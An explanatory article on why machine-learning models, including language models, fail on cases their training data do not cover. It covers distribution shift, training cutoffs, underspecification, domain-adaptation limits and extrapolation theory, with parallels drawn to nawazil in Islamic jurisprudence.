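# Why AI models fail on newly arising cases that their training data do not cover

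## Background: distribution shift and newly arising cases

A machine-learning model is a computer program that developers build from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They build a spam filter from messages that people have marked as spam or genuine, and a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from a very large collection of text. The examples describe situations that have already occurred, while people use the finished model on situations that occur later. Often the later situations are similar enough to the earlier ones that the model does well. But legislatures amend statutes and companies sell devices that nobody had described before, and on such newly arising cases a model with a good record can give a wrong answer with no outward sign of trouble. Jurists faced this difficulty long before computers existed, because they also apply existing rules to new cases.

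### How developers fit and test a model

Fitting begins with pairs. Each pair consists of an input, x, and the correct answer for it, y, which practitioners call the label. The model, f, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it (its parameters), and a loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) lies from y. A computer changes the parameters, usually in many small steps, so as to lower the average loss over the n examples:

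training error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

In the first and largest stage of a language model's training, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word or piece of a word.

*Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, gives an invented example. Researchers record the height (H), weekly hours of exercise (E), weekly calories (C) and weight (W) of 200 randomly chosen residents of Princeton. They set 40 aside and fit a formula to the other 160, getting W = 50 + H + 0.1C − 4E. The average squared error is 100 for both groups, so the formula misses a typical resident's weight by about 10 pounds.

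The 40 are set aside because a low training error is weak evidence that a model has learned a pattern, as it may have only memorised its examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students who revise from old exam papers. One memorises every answer; the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% right. The memoriser gets a perfect score if the exam repeats old questions, but may be unable to answer any new ones, while the other student may still get 90%. Models can memorise in a similar way. For example, a polynomial of high enough degree will pass exactly through any set of points with distinct x values, whether or not they follow a pattern.

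What developers want to know is the generalization error, which is the average loss over the whole distribution P that the examples came from:

generalization error = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn at random from P

Nobody can calculate this, since nobody has P written down, but the held-out examples give an estimate of it, as a poll does of a vote. The parameters were already final when the researchers turned to the 40 residents, so the average loss over those 40 is an ordinary sample average, though it can still be off by chance. The training error is not, because the computer chose the parameters to make it small. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this splitting of the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends, and also points to many reasons why good test results may not carry over to the real world.

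One of those reasons is a limit of the method itself. A held-out sample estimates the error only on P. Statisticians call the underlying assumption IID, for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every example in training, testing and later use is an independent draw from the same distribution. Unlike a law of physics, the Princeton formula is therefore not guaranteed to work for the people of Timbuktu, or for Princeton residents over seven feet tall, who are too few to affect the average error much however badly the formula fits them. Now suppose that gaining weight becomes fashionable in Princeton, and everyone eats more and exercises less. The formula predicts a higher weight for each of them, but no one fitted or tested it on people who had changed their habits on purpose, and a correlation among the original 200 residents may not hold after the change. The 40 held-out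 residents were a fair sample of the same town, but testing on them could not have revealed this problem. Dive into Deep Learning explains that if the distribution may change between training and use, we can't conclude anything about generalization without a further assumption.

### Three ways in which the distribution can shift

The training distribution is the range of situations a model learned from, together with how often each occurred. In symbols it is p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x with answer y. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the model meets in use. One can split p(x, y) in two ways:

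p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is correct, and p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input. Shifts are conventionally named by which of these distributions change and which stay the same.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the animals look different but the labels still apply. The same chapter describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. A classifier could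 separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other factors unrelated to the disease. Real patients would not have differed from healthy older men in those ways, and the company lost a lot of money.

Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. The usual example is medical, because diseases cause symptoms. Influenza produces much the same fever and cough in January as in July, but far more people have it in January. Suppose that fever with a cough occurs in 80% of patients who have influenza and in 10% of those who do not. If 5% of a clinic's patients have influenza in July, a patient with both symptoms has about a 30% chance of having it. If 40% have it in January, the chance is about 84%. A model trained on the July records will therefore underestimate the probability of influenza in January.

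Concept drift is a change over time in the correct label for the same input, so p(y|x) changes. For example, the same photograph of a jacket might deserve the label "fashionable" one year but not ten years later. In the influenza example, p(y|x) also changed, but only because the disease became more common, whereas the jacket's label changed because the standard for what is fashionable changed. Dive into Deep Learning calls this concept shift and includes differences between places, such as the names Americans in different regions give to soft drinks.

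Any of the three kinds of shift can occur over time. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* treat the kind of shift as largely separate from whether the change is over time, between environments or between groups of people. Using a model can also cause a shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon all of them wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy.

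Developers can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the frequency of an input in use and q(x) is its frequency in training. Examples typical of the new setting then count for more. The method needs inputs from the new setting but no labels for them. It fails where q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, because such inputs lie outside the support of the training data and there is no training example to weight. For label shift, developers can estimate the new p(y), the frequency of each category in use, from the model's answers on new inputs and the known rates at which it confuses one category with another. This requires that the new data contain only categories in the training data. A newly arising case may well lie outside the support of the training data or belong to a new category.

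Concept drift is harder to handle. If the change is slow, developers can keep updating the model with fresh labelled examples. If it is drastic, they can do little better than collect new labels and start again, according to Dive into Deep Learning. Its extreme example is a world in which all cats are suddenly called dogs and all dogs cats. The pictures stay the same, so inspecting them could not reveal the change. Something similar happens when a legislature amends a statute, because people keep asking about it in the same words even though the correct answer may have changed.

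### The training cutoff

Many models do not change after their developers finish them. Dive into Deep Learning mentions an advertising model that was not updated when the iPad came out, and a shop's recommendation system that keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Their developers gather text up to some point, train the model on it, and release a product that people may use for years. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data cover little or nothing.

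Coverage of events falls off gradually before a model's training cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A later model's training data will therefore include more about those last months. Developers can also connect a model to a search engine, which adds recent documents to its input without changing its parameters.

The cutoff causes more than one kind of shift. New products and names change p(x), while a new officeholder changes the correct answer to a question that people have asked for decades. Whether the second case counts as concept drift depends on whether x includes the date. If it does, "Who is the prime minister?" asked next year is a new question that no training example contains. But most people leave the date out, so unless the developers supply it, the model receives the same question, word for word, that its training data answers thousands of times with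 old answers.

### Nawazil: cases without a text or an earlier ruling

Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) has an old term for a newly arising case, nazila (plural nawazil), which in ordinary Arabic means a hardship that descends on people. In *What Is Meant by Nawazil?*, al-Musa defines the legal term as a newly arising matter on which existing jurisprudence has no explicit ruling. Al-Musa cites Ibn 'Abidin, a Hanafi jurist, who applied the word to questions on which a school's leading scholars found no specific text and so derived a ruling by reasoning and analogy (qiyas). Al-Musa also cites Zuhayli, a modern scholar, who applies it to situations that arise as social dealings grow and become more complex, and that no direct text or previous scholarly ruling covers. Zuhayli adds that these situations may concern only one region or nearly the whole Muslim world.

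Al-Musa's modern examples include surrogate motherhood, organ transplantation, milk banks and treated wastewater. A jurist could judge whether water is ritually pure by its present state or by its origin, and the two rules would agree on a great many older cases. They disagree on sewage from which a treatment plant has removed the impurities, because the first rule makes the water pure and the second makes it impure. Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding condition underspecification.

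Al-Musa holds that every nazila has a ruling within the Sacred Law, and that qualified people have a collective duty to work it out. Ansari, following Ibn 'Abidin, describes three layers of Hanafi literature: the founders' rulings in six widely transmitted books, their rulings in less well attested sources, and the nawazil, which later jurists derived for questions that the first two layers did not answer. Ansari adds that most of the school's common handbooks mix these layers without marking them. A model trained on those handbooks would see founders' rulings and later jurists' derivations in the same form.

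The word can mislead because jurists of the Maghrib and Andalusia also used *nawazil* for whole collections of legal opinions. Al-Furqan's *Classification of Andalusia and Maghribi Books of Nawazl* explains that the collections got this name because the opinions dealt with cases that had actually happened. Toledano (2009), in *Sijilmâsî's Manual of Maghribî 'amal, al-'Amal al-Muṭlaq*, accordingly translates the word as "precedents". It therefore covers both a new case that has no precedent and the precedent that case becomes once a jurist answers it and someone writes the answer down.

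A case is new to a model if the model's training data do not cover it, whether or not it is new to the law. Organ transplantation was a nazila for twentieth-century jurists, but they have since published many opinions on it, and a language model's training data probably include some of them. The research centre ZMO observes that the quality of a model's output depends on which texts exist in digital form and which of them developers chose, so a centuries-old ruling may be missing from the training data because no one has scanned the manuscript. Testing a model on cases its training data do not cover therefore does not necessarily test it on cases that are new to the law.

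Islamic Law Blog's *The Book and AI, Part 2* (2025) reports an objection from Muslim scholars that computational models look backward and therefore cannot resolve novel questions that need human judgement, but sets it aside as more speculative than the topic at hand. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), a study of language models' answers to religious questions, also identifies completely new questions as a greater challenge, because they call for ijtihad, a qualified jurist's effort to derive a ruling that the sources do not state. Any model's training data come from the past, but so do the books in any mufti's library, and neither remark is evidence that models must fail on new questions.

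*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper listed at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, is a more systematic attempt to connect the two fields. It notes that millions of Muslims consult language models for legal guidance, but that the specific ways the models fail remain uncharted. It proposes a taxonomy of six failure modes, each pairing a classical legal concept with a known class of machine-learning failure, and derives criteria for evaluating each mode. The paper highlights four features of fiqh: chains of transmission that authenticate a report, codified schools, formal grades of certainty, and institutions that confer scholarly authority.

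The grades of certainty show why such a pairing is attractive. Jurists separate what is definitive (qat'i) from what is only probable (zanni), and machine-learning researchers ask the related question of whether a model is calibrated, for example whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The paper concludes that fiqh makes a productive and underexplored test-bed for legal AI, which suggests where to look for failures but does not establish how often they occur.

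### Four kinds of novelty

People call a case "new" for at least four different reasons, and a model may cope with one kind and not another.

A case may combine familiar facts in a rare way. Islamic inheritance law assigns fixed fractions to close relatives. If a man leaves a wife, two daughters and both parents, the wife is entitled to 1/8, the daughters to 2/3 together, and each parent to 1/6. These shares add up to 27/24, so Sunni jurists reduce them all in proportion, and the wife receives 1/9. The rules are old, but the number of possible families is enormous, and few appear in worked examples. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes a language-model system for computing such shares and identifies two main sources of remaining error: uncommon combinations of denominators, and cases in which nearer relatives exclude more distant ones across several generations. Rarity may not be the only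 cause, since these cases also require longer calculations.

Second, a case may involve a kind of fact that no rule covers. In Islamic law, a woman who nurses another's child becomes its milk-mother, and this tie bars certain marriages. A milk bank pools milk from many donors and gives it to infants whose families may never learn the donors' names. The classical texts contain no ruling on this arrangement, so there was no correct label to collect until jurists had considered it.

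Sometimes the facts are ordinary and the rule has changed. At the end of 2018 the state of Utah lowered its blood-alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08% to 0.05%. A driver who measures 0.06% was under the limit one day and over it the next. This is concept drift in its purest form, and the older answer, having had decades to accumulate, may well be the commoner one in the training data. (How much such changes cost a model in accuracy is a matter for tests in which the law changes.)

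Finally, a case may depend on an event that happened after the training cutoff. If a model's training data end in March, they don't include the result of an election in May. No rule is missing or has changed, and anyone can look up the result in a newspaper.

The kinds overlap in practice. When a legislature amends a statute after the training cutoff, the amendment is both a changed rule and a later event. A search engine may be enough to handle it, if the model uses the new text instead of the old. When the first milk bank opened, search would not have found a ruling on it, because none existed yet.

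## When past data do not settle the answer

A licensing office has a record of 1,000 past decisions on small motorised machines. Every machine that needed a licence had a petrol engine and could exceed 25 km/h, and every exempt machine was electric and slower. The rules "only petrol machines need a licence" and "only fast machines need a licence" both fit this record perfectly. Then manufacturers start selling electric bicycles that reach 45 km/h, which need a licence under the second rule but not the first.

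| Machine | Past decisions | Next year's cases | "Petrol" rule | "Fast" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, petrol | 500 | 35% | licence | licence |
| Slow, electric | 500 | 35% | exempt | exempt |
| Fast, electric | 0 | 30% | exempt | licence |

Next year one rule will score 100% and the other 70%, but no past case shows which rule will do better. Setting some of the 1,000 decisions aside as a test does not help, because both rules score 100% on those too. A million more decisions about the same two kinds of machine would not help either.

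### Three meanings of "outside the data"

In geometry, a case lies outside the data if it falls outside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use this definition and argue that almost every input to a modern model lies outside its training data. They cite a theorem that, for examples spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, about 2^(d/2)/d are needed to enclose a typical new point. With d = 100 that is already some 11 trillion examples, and a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, has 150,528 dimensions, one for each number that encodes it. Even after the images are compressed, most fall outside the hull unless very few numbers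 are kept. A trained network summarises each image in 512 numbers, and when the researchers kept only 10 of these, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

Image classifiers still do well on test images outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside it does not indicate poor performance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional learning requires leaving the hull even when training and test examples come from the same distribution. Lying inside the hull doesn't guarantee good performance either. Suppose an office judges machines by speed alone, and has exempted everything below 15 km/h and licensed everything above 40. A machine that does 28 km/h is inside the hull, but the office's past decisions don't show where between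 15 and 40 the limit lies.

The support of the training distribution is a better guide. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it as the set of points x such that every open region around x, however small, has a probability above zero. The support depends on the distribution rather than the particular sample, so an ordinary new photograph can lie inside the support but outside the hull. For newly arising cases, the relevant kind of extrapolation is giving an answer for an input outside the support. Chen and Xia show that the training distribution does not constrain the conditional probability p(y|x) for such inputs. For example, the past distribution is compatible with any probability, from 0 to 1, that a fast electric bicycle needs a licence.

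Finally, a case may lie outside the range in which the learned rule holds. That range depends on the world, and it may be narrower or wider than the support of the training distribution. The Princeton weight formula may be badly wrong for residents over seven feet tall, although a few of them live in the town. Conversely, a law of physics fitted to a narrow range of measurements may hold far beyond it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the sine function. A polynomial with five terms follows the sine closely between −π and π. At π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 again and the polynomial is about 796. The paper's neural network, trained on the sine between −π and π, had an error of 0.3% in that range. Between π and 3π, its error was 155.9% against the sine and about 100% against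 the polynomial, so it followed neither.

### What counts as new for a model trained on the internet

Whether an electric bicycle is a new case for a language model is best judged by the features on which the answer depends, here engine and speed, and whether the training data contain that combination of them. Comparing the exact text doesn't help, because almost any long question is a string of characters that nobody has typed before. Nor does it help to check whether the question lies outside the support of "text that people write", since hardly anything does when almost any sentence has some chance of appearing on the internet.

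*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) offers one way to define which new cases the training data cover. If swapping one fragment of an input for another never changes the output in the training examples, a learner can treat the two fragments as interchangeable and apply known answers to new inputs. The coverage is the set of inputs that can be reached from the training examples by chains of such swaps, and a learner that relies on swapping alone cannot get beyond it. For example, a petrol scooter from a new manufacturer is covered if past decisions never depended on the make, but a fast electric bicycle is not covered because no two past cases differ only in the engine.

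It is harder to check whether a case is new to a commercial model, because outsiders often cannot see the training data. For such models, *OODBench* (2026), a set of test images for systems that handle both pictures and text, infers from a drop in performance that inputs are out-of-distribution. This risks being circular, because novelty can explain a failure only if there is some evidence of novelty besides the failure itself.

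### The argument, premise by premise

The licence example is an instance of a short general argument:

1. Training data constrain a model's answers only at inputs that the data cover.
2. The newly arising case lies outside the support of the data.
3. So the data alone do not fix the answer to it.

Any rule that fits the data can be changed to give a different answer only for fast electric bicycles, which the data do not include. The changed rule has the same training error and held-out error as the original, and the same value on any other score computed from past cases, so no such score can favour the right rule.

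Rules that differ slightly on the old cases are a little easier to tell apart. Aguilar and colleagues consider two candidate processes that differ by ε on average within the training range, and n measurements with noise of size σ. They prove that, for at least one of the two candidates, any test for the true process succeeds with probability at most Φ(√n ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of the noise, this limit is 56% with 1,000 measurements. In the licence example, the rules agree exactly on every past case, so ε is zero and no test is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. A few observations from just beyond the old range can distinguish such rules. For example, a single reliable decision about a fast electric bicycle would show whether the rule is "petrol" or "fast".

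Under this conclusion, a model may still answer correctly, but a right answer would depend partly on luck or on a source other than the data. Those who think that models can cope with new cases have three natural replies. First, every learner has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that carries it beyond the examples, so premise 1 understates what training achieves. Second, premise 2 may be false of a model that has read most of what people have written. Third, nobody has to rely on the data alone, because a user can put the missing rule in the prompt. Before these replies, though, we should consider a more modest kind of help, which is new cases that nobody has decided yet.

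### New cases without their answers

Suppose that the office has next year's applications but not the decisions on them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much such unlabelled inputs can guarantee. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ

Here h is the model's rule, S is the source (the old cases) and T is the target (the new ones). ε_T(h) is the rule's error on new cases, which the office wants to know, and ε_S(h) is its error on old cases, which the office can measure. The divergence d(S,T) measures how much the old and new inputs differ. Any two rules that the learner might choose disagree at some rate on old cases and at some rate on new ones, and d(S,T) is twice the largest gap between these rates across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires no labels. λ is the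 smallest combined error on old and new cases that any one of these rules achieves.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On new cases, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on new cases than on old ones. On old cases, it is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

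If the only candidate rules are "petrol" and "fast", they disagree on 0% of old cases and 30% of new ones, so ½d is 0.30. Both have ε_S = 0, and one of them is right in both years, so λ is also zero. The bound therefore guarantees an error of at most 30%, which is exactly the wrong rule's error on the new cases. Because the bound is the same for both rules, the office can use it to see how large the error could be, but not to choose between them. The office also cannot verify λ without decisions on new cases. If the legislature exempted half of the fast electric bicycles because of their weight, each rule would be wrong on 15% of next year's cases and λ would be 0.15.

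A better algorithm cannot solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) again considers a learner with labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. In one example, points lie at equal intervals along a line, alternating between old cases, all labelled 0, and new cases, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so the covariate-shift assumption holds, and as the intervals shrink, the two sets of inputs become as similar as one likes. Yet the best cut-off rule for the old cases is wrong on nearly all the new ones. The paper also proves a general theorem that covers the licence example. Even if p(y|x) stays the same and some rule in a small, known class does well on both sets, no algorithm can guarantee success without labelled new cases.

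The weighting of old examples that corrects for covariate shift, known as importance weighting, meets the same obstacle. It works because multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns the average loss on new cases, a sum of p_T(x) times the loss at x, into an average over old cases in which each example has the weight

w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)

In the licence example, the two familiar kinds of machine each have a weight of w = 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. For fast electric bicycles the weight would be 0.30/0, which is undefined. Both rules have zero weighted error, but the weights cover only 70% of next year's cases, and the rules disagree on the other 30%.

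Weighting works little better when p_S is tiny but not zero. If one past decision in 1,000 had concerned a fast electric bicycle, its weight would be 300, and a clerk's mistake in that one case would decide the outcome. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this instability in finite samples as a known weakness of the method. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) extends weighting to new cases outside the old support by treating them separately, but this requires labelled examples from the new region, which do not exist for a newly arising case.

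### Underspecification in trained models

The problem in the two-feature licence example also occurs in models of practical size, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. When those models disagree on new cases, arbitrary details of training determine which answer the user gets.

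Their simplest case is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so one can estimate only this difference from the case counts, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The early curves are the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and about 5% in the second.

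The researchers then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices during training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary photographs were not useful for predicting which classifiers would do better on the pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. One hundred versions of the language model BERT were almost equally good at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

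With underspecification, a sound rule fits the training data as well as an unsound one, and chance determines which one the model learns. A spurious feature that improves the model's score is a different problem. For instance, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious moles helped one skin-cancer model on its training distribution, so retraining on the same images would probably produce the same fault.

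Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy found the same effect more recently in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), where they adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds. Word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection. The seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. The seed also changed how unequally the model served different groups of speakers. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech made this inequality more dependent on the seed. Increasing it to 960 hours, with more varied data, reduced that dependence but did not remove it. Six runs is a small sample, and the researchers treat some of their estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude, but adding more of the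 same data evidently does not solve the problem.

### Wider coverage

Advocates of scale argue, with good reason, that a large enough training set leaves few cases uncovered. Researchers used to test image models on blurred or noisy photographs because the training collections of the time contained only clean ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that web-scale collections are full of blur and noise, so a good score on the older test no longer shows that a model can handle something new. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) retrained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on natural photographs only. CLIP had been admired for recognising objects in drawings and other renditions, but it did much worse on them after this change, which showed that scale had helped largely by including such images in the training data.

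Factual questions seem to follow the same pattern. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, answering them depends on memorisation more than other tasks do, and this dependence grows with model size. A model can only memorise answers that appeared in its training text.

But Li and colleagues also built six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of small tiles that are themselves pictures, and chose them because they are very unlikely to occur on the web. The researchers tested 58 vision models, and 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or outperformed the best people. This is evidence that a model can do well outside its training distribution, and it challenges the view that models merely repeat their training data. However, the experiment tested covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels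 do not. A dog behind a pattern of stickers is still a dog, and its label was settled before anyone made the picture, whereas the correct label in the licence example is in doubt.

Larger models also agree with one another more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, the larger models became more similar again, while the smallest never did, and models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. This suggests that scale reduces one symptom of underspecification. But fifty models that had all settled on "petrol" would agree perfectly and could all be wrong. And if the answer depends on a decision nobody has made yet, more text will not supply it.

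### Rules supplied in the prompt

If a user pastes in a statute that requires a licence for every machine faster than 25 km/h, the model can apply that rule instead of guessing which rule lay behind the 1,000 decisions. The argument above still holds, because the answer comes from the statute and not from past data, but it matters much less in practice. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics can settle an open question whose answer appears in no training text.

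Aguilar and colleagues show that changing a model's inputs can greatly reduce its error beyond the training range. They gave the sine problem to TabPFN, a ready-made model for tables of numbers, without altering its parameters. Its error beyond the training range was 226.2% when the input was x, but 0.1% when the inputs were sin x and cos x. Because these two functions repeat, the new inputs take the same values beyond the training range as within it, so they no longer lie outside the support. Choosing these inputs required knowing that the process was periodic.

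A model can also fail when it has the right information. In another experiment, the candidate functions are x² and 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between. At x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms turns x² into a straight line, and ordinary linear regression on the transformed data extended this line with an error of 3.2%. TabPFN, given the same transformed data, still had an error of 85.4% because its predictions stayed within the range of values in that data.

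A prompt can also leave the answer open. For example, a statute that requires a licence for "motorcycles" leaves open whether a fast electric bicycle is one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined how language models handle vague descriptions of programming tasks. On one benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote for a task behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the test. In those cases the model had settled on one reading, often not the intended one, and asking repeatedly would not have revealed the problem to a user. For a newly arising case, there may also be no explicit rule to add to the prompt.

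### Inductive bias

Learners never rely on data alone. Without some assumption about unseen inputs, a learner could not generalise at all, even to an ordinary test photograph. But the usual assumptions often don't settle which rule to use, or settle it without regard to the facts. A preference for simple rules does not help the licensing office choose between "petrol" and "fast", because each mentions one feature. A program that copies the most similar past case will match a fast electric bicycle to either a fast petrol machine or a slow electric one, depending on how its designers weighted engine type against speed.

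Training on other data gives a model a bias of its own. TimesFM, a general forecasting model that Aguilar and colleagues also tried, continued the sine wave with an error of only 8.9%, presumably because its training data included many waves. But when they gave it values from the polynomial, which were barely distinguishable from those of the sine wave, it continued them as a wave too, with an error of 99.8%.

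A language model would probably do better than the two-rule program at the licensing office. Its training data include traffic laws from many countries and arguments about why speed is dangerous, so it might well pick "fast". Whether that is right depends on why the office required licences. "Fast" is the natural extension if the office wanted safer roads, but "petrol" is if it wanted to limit fumes. Jurists look for the reason behind a rule when they extend it, and the list of past decisions doesn't include that reason.

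### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

Recent theoretical work is mostly about which assumptions, if true, would be enough to settle the answer. One such assumption is invariance, which means that some relationship between features and answers holds in every environment, while accidental correlations vary. A method called REx pushes a model towards rules whose error is similar in all the training environments. Suppose that the 1,000 decisions came from ten provinces. If the decisions in every province covered only fast petrol machines and slow electric ones, both rules would be invariant and REx could not distinguish between them. If one province had also exempted some slow petrol mopeds, only the "petrol" rule would fail there.

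The environments must therefore differ in the right way, and even then invariance may not be enough. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) cites results showing that invariance alone can be insufficient for classification. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds no general guarantee when new environments can be of any kind, but proves that learning is possible if the environments share enough structure and the learner has seen enough of them. An invariant feature also doesn't help when it takes values absent from the source data. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) states formally that no algorithm with only source data can guarantee accurate answers for such values.

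A much stronger assumption is that the true function is analytic, meaning so smooth that its exact values on any small interval determine all the others. *ANGLE* (2026) uses this assumption to derive extrapolation for a model of directions and angles. In practice, the assumption is less useful because measurements are noisy. The sine and the five-term polynomial are both analytic, and noise is enough to hide the slight difference between them from −π to π.

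For new combinations of familiar features, the most useful assumption is that the features contribute separately. Go back to the province that exempted slow petrol mopeds, and give each kind of machine a score of 1 if it needs a licence and 0 if it does not. If engine and speed each add a fixed amount to the score, then

fast electric = slow electric + fast petrol − slow petrol = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1

and the bicycle needs a licence. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) proves a result of this type for classifiers with an additive structure. They can extrapolate to any combination that one can build by adding and subtracting combinations in the training data, with coefficients that sum to one. The original record contains only two kinds of machine, and from those alone no such sum yields a fast electric bicycle. The mopeds are what make the inference possible.

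The past cases do not make the additive rule safe, because a third rule also fits all three kinds: a machine needs a licence only if it is both petrol and fast. Let E be 1 for electric machines and 0 for petrol ones, and let F be 1 for fast machines and 0 for slow ones. The additive rule is F, and the third rule is F − E×F. The term E×F is 0 for every machine in the record and 1 only for the fast electric bicycle. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) analyses this situation, in which the data include each of two components without the other but never both together. Adding any multiple of E×F to a rule changes none of its predictions on the training data, so even an ideal learner with unlimited data of the same kind could not find the right multiple. The paper distinguishes this problem from a model's uncertainty. The distinction matters in practice because a procedure that looks for the cases where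 a fitted model is most uncertain may miss the measurement that would settle the question.

Researchers have proved similar guarantees for several other structures. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists some of these structures, including linear effects and tables of outcomes in which a few underlying factors explain most of the variation, and notes that each guarantee holds only under its own conditions. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses a continuous measure of how well training covered the parts of a task, instead of a yes-or-no test of whether it did.

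Methods in this work often require the parts of a new case to be familiar. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) can recover how variables act together, under its assumptions about noise, if the training data span the range of each variable separately. *SEDGE* (2026), on generating new examples, requires each individual value to have appeared in training, so that only the combination is new. The fast electric bicycle meets this condition because the office has dealt with electric machines and with fast ones. A hydrogen-powered machine would not meet it, however many combinations of petrol, electricity and speed the record contained.

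## What models do with unfamiliar inputs

A trained model returns an answer for every input, even when its training data do not determine the correct one. In those cases, the answer usually depends on the model's design and on what was common in its training data, and researchers can predict it in some settings.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. In one very common design, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. With one input x and one layer of such units, the network's output is a sum of terms of the form

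a × max(0, wx + b)

Each term's graph is a straight line with one bend. The graph of the sum is therefore a chain of straight pieces, and beyond the last bend it is a single straight line. For example, max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 1) equals x² at x = 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 10 it is 28, while x² is 100.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that networks' predictions straighten out almost at once outside the training data, although in principle the last bend could lie much further away. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of many trained networks outside the training range, in directions leading away from the origin, and R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99. They also proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the difference between the slope at distance t and its final value shrinks like 1/t. Such networks fail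 to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolate linear functions well, but only if the training data extend in every direction. Xu and colleagues connect this condition with accidental correlations. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly.

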